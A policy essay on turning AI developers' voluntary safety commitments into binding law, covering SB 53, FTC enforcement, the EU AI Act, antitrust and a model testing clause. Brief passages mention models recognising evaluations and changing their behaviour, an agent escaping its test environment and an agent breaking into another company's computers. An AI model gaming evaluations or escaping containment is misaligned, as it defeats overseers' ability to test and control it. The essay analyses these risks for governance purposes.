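Anthropic covers severe risks in two documents: the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 and uses to comply with SB 53 and similar laws. Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to express its view of best practice, even where that view goes beyond the law or differs from it.

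Under California's SB 53, only a breach of the official framework is a violation in itself. If Anthropic had put its most ambitious goals in that framework, it could have faced a penalty each time it fell short. Because the goals are in its voluntary policy instead, Anthropic can try things that may not work and drop them without the formalities the law requires.

The platforms similarly dropped commitments before the EU's disinformation code gained legal force. Anthropic didn't have to, because it could leave the riskier promises in a document the state doesn't enforce. That is better for the public than deleting them, but someone who hears that Anthropic's safety framework is now legally binding may think this refers to the unenforced document.

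Voluntary safeguards aren't entirely separate from the law, because SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, wherever those statements appear. If Anthropic claimed in a risk report that it had tested a safeguard when it hadn't, California could act even though the safeguard was voluntary. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

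### Public promises under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, offers another way to enforce a voluntary promise. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost any industry, so it needs no new law to cover AI. It can act on a company's claim regardless of which document contains it.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026)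 reports that Anthropic warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Privacy policies are a good precedent. American companies long had no general federal duty to publish one, but the FTC treated a company that broke its published policy as having deceived its customers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order that binds the company for years and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

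An AI developer's promise could harden in the same two stages. For example, if a company advertised that outside experts tested every model before release, then released one untested by them, the FTC could demand an order requiring the tests. That order would make the voluntary promise a legal obligation without new legislation.

Most safety frameworks would be harder to enforce this way. The FTC would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. Few customers have read a framework in detail, and it is hard to prove in court that a company broke a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. A company that openly withdraws a promise hasn't necessarily deceived anyone either. The agency could still argue that a practice was unfair, but it would then have to show that the practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury,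 whatever the company had promised.

Enforcement under consumer law can also make companies more cautious about making promises. A developer that publishes no framework gives the FTC fewer statements to check. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large companies to publish a framework, though they can still word it vaguely.

### How credible is the threat of stricter laws?

A developer deciding how much to promise will also estimate how likely a stricter law is. By late 2026, American developers had some reasons to think one more likely and others to think it less likely.

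Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature.

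In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and impose civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation lasting 30 days could cost $7.5 million. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development.

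President Trump has been inconsistent about regulation. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

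If a developer thinks Congress has an even chance of passing a strong bill, and Trump a one-in-five chance of signing it, it will put the probability of the bill becoming law at 10 per cent. That is half the probability of the weakest threat in the paint example. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that the threat of legislation can be weak even when Congress is friendly to it. A serious accident could change both estimates within days.

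The threat of state legislation is stronger. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, yet SB 53 took effect the following month and Illinois passed a stricter law seven months after the order. Differing state laws would also give developers a reason to support a single federal law, particularly if it overrode the state ones. They might then lobby for a weak federal law, which would leave the public with less protection than it has now.

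Even a strong threat of legislation wouldn't reward a developer for keeping its promises, because Congress has not said that it will legislate if a review finds that the companies have broken them, or refrain if they have kept them. Whether a bill passes depends far more on elections, accidents and the president's views than on whether a developer such as Google DeepMind followed its framework.

#### Britain's decision to start with principles

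Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party, now in government, said it would introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Two and a half years later, Britain has no such law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded on 30 November with an international plan instead. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated agreement on these principles should come before a British bill.

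There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are based abroad, and a strict British law might lead them to release their models elsewhere first. Common principles would also make it harder for companies to play one country off against another. But the international promises that governments obtained in Seoul in 2024 included no review of results and no consequence for failure. If the Manchester Compact lacks them too, it will have delayed a British law in exchange for more promises of the same kind. Burnham could avoid this by publishing a draft bill now and setting a date to introduce it if the G20 hasn't agreed.

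## Which conditions for successful hardening hold for frontier AI

Britain could still add a review date and a consequence for failure to its proposed compact, and the older schemes suggest what else it would need. Six conditions explain much of why some commitments hardened in time and others didn't. These conditions come from a handful of European cases and can serve as a checklist, but they haven't been tested as a theory.

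1. The promise is measurable, as the car makers' 140 grams was and the first disinformation code was not.
2. A tester has access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. jugendschutz.net could report posts from ordinary user accounts.
3. Everyone knows beforehand which result sets off the stricter stage. German youth media law had a review but no trigger, and a failed rule on filters survived for nine years.
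4. A rule is ready to apply. The European Commission had to draft its limits for cars from scratch.
5. Each company has its own duty, so that a company like YouTube doesn't pay for Twitter's failure.
6. The harm stays tolerable while the process runs. A drawer full of old phone chargers could wait for a law.

### Measures, testers and triggers

AI developers can make measurable promises about particular safeguards. Anthropic compared its automated attack system with the outsiders it rewards for finding flaws, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. An outside laboratory could repeat this comparison.

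Nobody has a comparable measure for whether a model is safe overall. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. A model can learn to recognise an evaluation without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test.

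Outside testers get their best access when developers invite them. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but the company controlled part of what METR could study and publish. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The European Commission can legally demand access to a model, but by early December 2026 it had not publicly done so.

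The trigger is the condition that frontier AI meets least well. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission replace an inadequate code of practice with binding rules, but doesn't define "inadequate" or set a deadline for the Commission's decision. The American state laws contain no trigger for stricter rules. The numerical thresholds in all these laws mostly determine which models and companies the laws cover, and even they can miss models they were meant to cover. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a capability which needs 10²⁶ computing operations in training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation each time someone uses it. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, so it would cover the first model but could miss the second.

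Europe has a rule about half ready, because the Commission could start from the code's text and wouldn't need a new act of Parliament. California can punish developers for ignoring their own safety frameworks, but it has no stricter text to replace a weak one.

The condition that frontier AI meets best is that duties fall on individual companies, as they do under both the AI Act and the state laws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) goes further and proposes regulating the company instead of the single model, partly because developers now update models almost weekly. This would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers' own frameworks meet the condition less well, because several let a company relax its safeguards when a rival skimps on safety.

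### How long hardening takes

The delay between a promise and a binding duty is a sum of four parts:

*delay* = *review* + *decision* + *legislation* + *compliance*

The table gives the length of each part in months. The review part runs from the promise to the first official finding that tested it, and the decision part ends when the authority turns to legislation. The last row is a guess at how quickly the Commission could use its fallback under the AI Act.

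| | Review | Decision | Legislation | Compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1998 to 2012 | 83 | 20 | 26 | 33 | 162 |
| German hate-speech law, 2015 to 2017 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 22 |
| AI Act fallback (assumed) | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 21 |

The car law came after 129 months, and its first targets applied from 2012. The German law took effect after about 22 months, though some of its duties began a little later.

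Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fable 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. That is an average of four and a half months between major models, leaving out the smaller ones. Rivals keep a similar pace. In February, Anthropic and OpenAI launched competing models on the same day, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026). At that rate, a developer would release about five major models in the time Germany took to replace the hate-speech pledge, and almost 29 in the time Europe took to pass the car law. (Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced on 30 November, may lengthen its next interval.)

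Car makers usually keep a model in production for about seven years, so even the slow car process lasted less than two product generations. Measured in product generations, an AI law passed at Germany's speed would come later than the car law did.

The comparison gets worse if progress accelerates. METR estimates that Anthropic now moves at twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks. If the whole field did the same, 22 months would bring as much progress as 44 used to. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complains that Congress can take several years to act, in which time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". Amodei runs a company that profits from such expectations, but the comparison looks bad even at the pace of early 2026.

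A legislature could eliminate two of the four parts of the delay, the decision and the legislation, by passing the rule in advance and specifying which review result triggers it. This would have saved 10 of the 22 months in Germany and 46 of the 162 months for cars. For cars, an earlier review could have saved even more.

### When nobody can undo the harm

Europe's car law came late but still prevented most of the emissions that would have followed it. A late law on biological weapons might come after people had already died in an epidemic it could have prevented.

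A simple inequality shows how much this matters. A government should act on a warning if

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the warning is right, *H* is the harm if it is, *r* is the share of that harm a later law could still prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting now. Suppose holding back a model for a few months costs $1 billion and the possible harm is $500 billion. If a later law could still prevent 90 per cent of the harm, the government should act now only if *p* is above 2 per cent. If a later law could prevent none of it, the government should act now if *p* is above 0.2 per cent.

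In the second case, a trigger that depends on harm occurring is nearly worthless, because it could prevent a repetition but the first catastrophe may be the one that matters. The trigger has to be an earlier event, such as a failed test of a safeguard, a missed deadline or an agent breaking out of its test environment. The incidents of July 2026 were warnings of this kind.

Early triggers will produce more false alarms, which is a good reason to make their consequences moderate and reversible. Blocking one dangerous function for a month costs a company much less than withdrawing its main product. Many of the harms covered by AI developers' commitments, such as unmarked AI-generated images, can wait for an ordinary review.

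### What favours AI and what doesn't

The small number of frontier developers helps more than the small number of car makers did, because a regulator could know each developer well without a large staff. Some laws are already in force, so governments can build on them. Some developers also ask for regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to block dangerous models, with penalties tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. No car maker is known to have asked for anything similar in 1998.

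These advantages make a rule easier to write and impose, but they don't help regulators tell when a model is dangerous, which is harder than assessing harm was in the older industries. A laboratory could measure a car's carbon dioxide emissions, if imperfectly, but a regulator who tests a model can't be sure it will behave the same way later.

Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so a trigger tied to release may come too late. According to a legal analysis cited by Ansari, the AI Act covers most internal use, but Ansari adds that nobody has worked out what the duties would mean in practice. Anthropic thinks it is plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its own staff would probably be among the first to use such a system.

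International competition makes it harder for a country to act alone, because if it holds back its developers, foreign ones may overtake them. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one to a month-long test that foreign companies would also have to pass to sell in a large market. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline is far from a common rule.

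### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes it risky for frontier AI developers to negotiate a joint promise as the car makers did, even though there are so few of them.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that rivals harm their customers by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

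The plaintiffs say it is illegal for companies to slow down together, but they don't object if a company slows down by itself. In a July statement cited in the complaint, senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Companies are therefore reluctant to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs must prove that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult. Even if they lose, the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against a more definite promise.

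Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Earlier that year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

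FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

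In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarised the views of antitrust experts it had consulted. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One recalled that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas an agency can easily withdraw guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

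Companies can probably share methods for testing models or blocking attacks without violating antitrust law, particularly through an intermediary, which Ball considers necessary. Agreeing on how fast to develop new models is much riskier. If a statute sets the same limit for every company, they don't need an agreement, and the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for such a law. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to legislate sooner. One of the Chamber's experts likewise preferred regulation in advance to any exemption.

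### Three designs for rules that tighten over time

#### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad legal principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI systems safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers comply, and governments would urgently build the regulators' expertise. The principles would probably give way to more specific rules as knowledge grew, although some requirements could be specific from the start.

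They base this advice on seven assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if the assumptions are wrong.

The advice suits a field in which the best test may change within a year. But principles are expensive to enforce, and the AI Office would struggle to supervise every developer closely with its present staff. "Over time" also sets no deadline, so a regulator could keep waiting for better knowledge, as the German states did with filters. The law could require the regulator to review each principle every year and either replace it with a rule or publish its reasons for keeping it.

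#### Licensed private bodies

Ball proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. A certified developer would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, people harmed when a user misused its models generally couldn't sue the developer for damages. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

This resembles German youth media protection, where members of an industry body also get legal protection. It gives companies a much stronger reason to join than the GDPR codes do. Competing bodies could adapt faster than a single regulator and pass safety information between companies that may not exchange it directly.

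However, developers may choose the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they would depend on a government that notices lax certification and is willing to withdraw a body's licence. In Germany, withdrawal was too drastic to be a very credible threat. The protection also covers only misuse by users, which excludes cases where a developer's own agent breaks into another company's computers, as happened in July 2026. The bargain therefore gives developers less reason to prepare for such cases. And because joining is voluntary, a company can stay out and remain subject mostly to existing law.

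#### Anthropic's regulatory ladder

Anthropic describes the right framework as a "regulatory ladder" whose requirements rise with risk. Current models would need transparency and basic oversight. More capable models would need stricter outside testing and incident reporting, and the most advanced might need something closer to the regulation of nuclear energy or finance.

The company set itself a deadline of 1 July 2026 to turn this into proposals for policymakers, and later said that its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, had met the goal. The framework would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them. Governments could start with a lighter version and adapt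 it as models and evaluators improve.

The ladder fits review-triggered hardening well, but Anthropic's published summary doesn't specify which finding moves a company up a step, or by when. Without a set trigger and deadline, each step needs a new political decision that companies can lobby against.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The thresholds are clear, but someone would still have to forecast the harm, and a company could dispute any forecast.

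Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now, and that it could forestall stronger rules later. A weak law, like a moderately good voluntary scheme, can forestall stricter rules by reducing the demand for them.

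Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices and said it didn't contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill as a template suggests the company would accept it. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The episode shows why a government shouldn't treat a developer's support for regulation as support for any particular rule.

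Anthropic has since promised a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. By 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or its reasons for not making one.

### The case against hardening early

Early rules can make companies keep using tests that no longer work well. If a law had required developers to pay outsiders to attack their safeguards as a test, Anthropic would have had to continue even after its automated system did better, finishing in one or two days what had taken the outsiders weeks or months. Anthropic also used to check samples of its training data against the principles it wants its models to follow. It stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed, but a detailed rule requiring the checks would have forced it to continue them.

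Ball notes, for example, that many rules with thresholds based on training compute would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Schuett and colleagues add that specific rules can lead companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about risks.

Businesses also object to laws that leave the details for later. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) told New York's city council on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that standards should come before enforcement, because companies can't estimate the cost of rules that don't exist yet. The testimony concerned local bills on many kinds of AI, but a frontier developer could make the same objection to a duty to be "safe and secure".

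Lawmakers can't fully satisfy both objections, but they can set in law who tests, by when, and what happens after a failure, while letting a technical body update the test. The European law on phone chargers works roughly like this. The old test should stay in force until its replacement is ready, so that a dispute over the new one doesn't suspend the duty.

Waiting is also risky, which the critics tend to leave out, because a decision to wait can't be corrected if the harm is irreversible. A bad test wastes money and may create false confidence, but a regulator can fix it later.

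### A clause for one commitment

Suppose a legislature wants to harden the promise to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. It could pass this clause now:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Companies | Every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Measure | Harmful answers to 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, disguised by the best known methods |
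| Tester | A laboratory that the regulator chooses and pays from a levy on developers, with access to every model that staff or customers use |
| Date | Within 30 days of a model's first use outside the team that built it, always before public release, and every six months after that |
| Trigger | More than 10 harmful answers, or no completed test by the deadline |
| Default rule | The developer may not release the model. If it is already in use, then from 15 days after the deadline it must refuse all questions on a published list of biology topics, except from approved researchers, until it passes |

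The longest wait for a model already in use inside the company is 45 days, about a third of the average interval between Anthropic's major releases. The regulator doesn't have to decide anything after the test. Each year it may update the requests and the methods of disguise, but it can't suspend the default rule.

The limit of 10 leaves some room for chance. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.5 per cent of such requests would fail about 1 test in 75, and one that does so for 2 per cent would pass about 1 in 100. Near 1 per cent, the result is mostly luck, so the clause makes the count final. Otherwise every narrow failure would lead to an argument about margins of error, like the one over Anthropic's doubled pace of progress.

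The clause could still fail, partly because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one. The tester would also have to measure persistent attacks, which are much harder to count, including those that split a dangerous question into many harmless ones.

A developer might pass the test with one version of a model and then run another. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which could eventually help a regulator detect such a switch. But Ansari finds that current tools for checking models in use work mainly when the company running the model cooperates. The developer could also postpone the first deadline by counting hundreds of employees as part of "the team that built it".

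The default rule is useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can remove the safeguards. The laboratory would have to test what such models can do without safeguards before they are released, and many more would fail.

If a missed testing deadline blocks a release, a government that disliked a developer could stop its next release by not sending a tester. Lawmakers could excuse the developer when the regulator causes the delay, but then a government that wanted to protect the developer could help it avoid the test by not giving the testing laboratory a contract.
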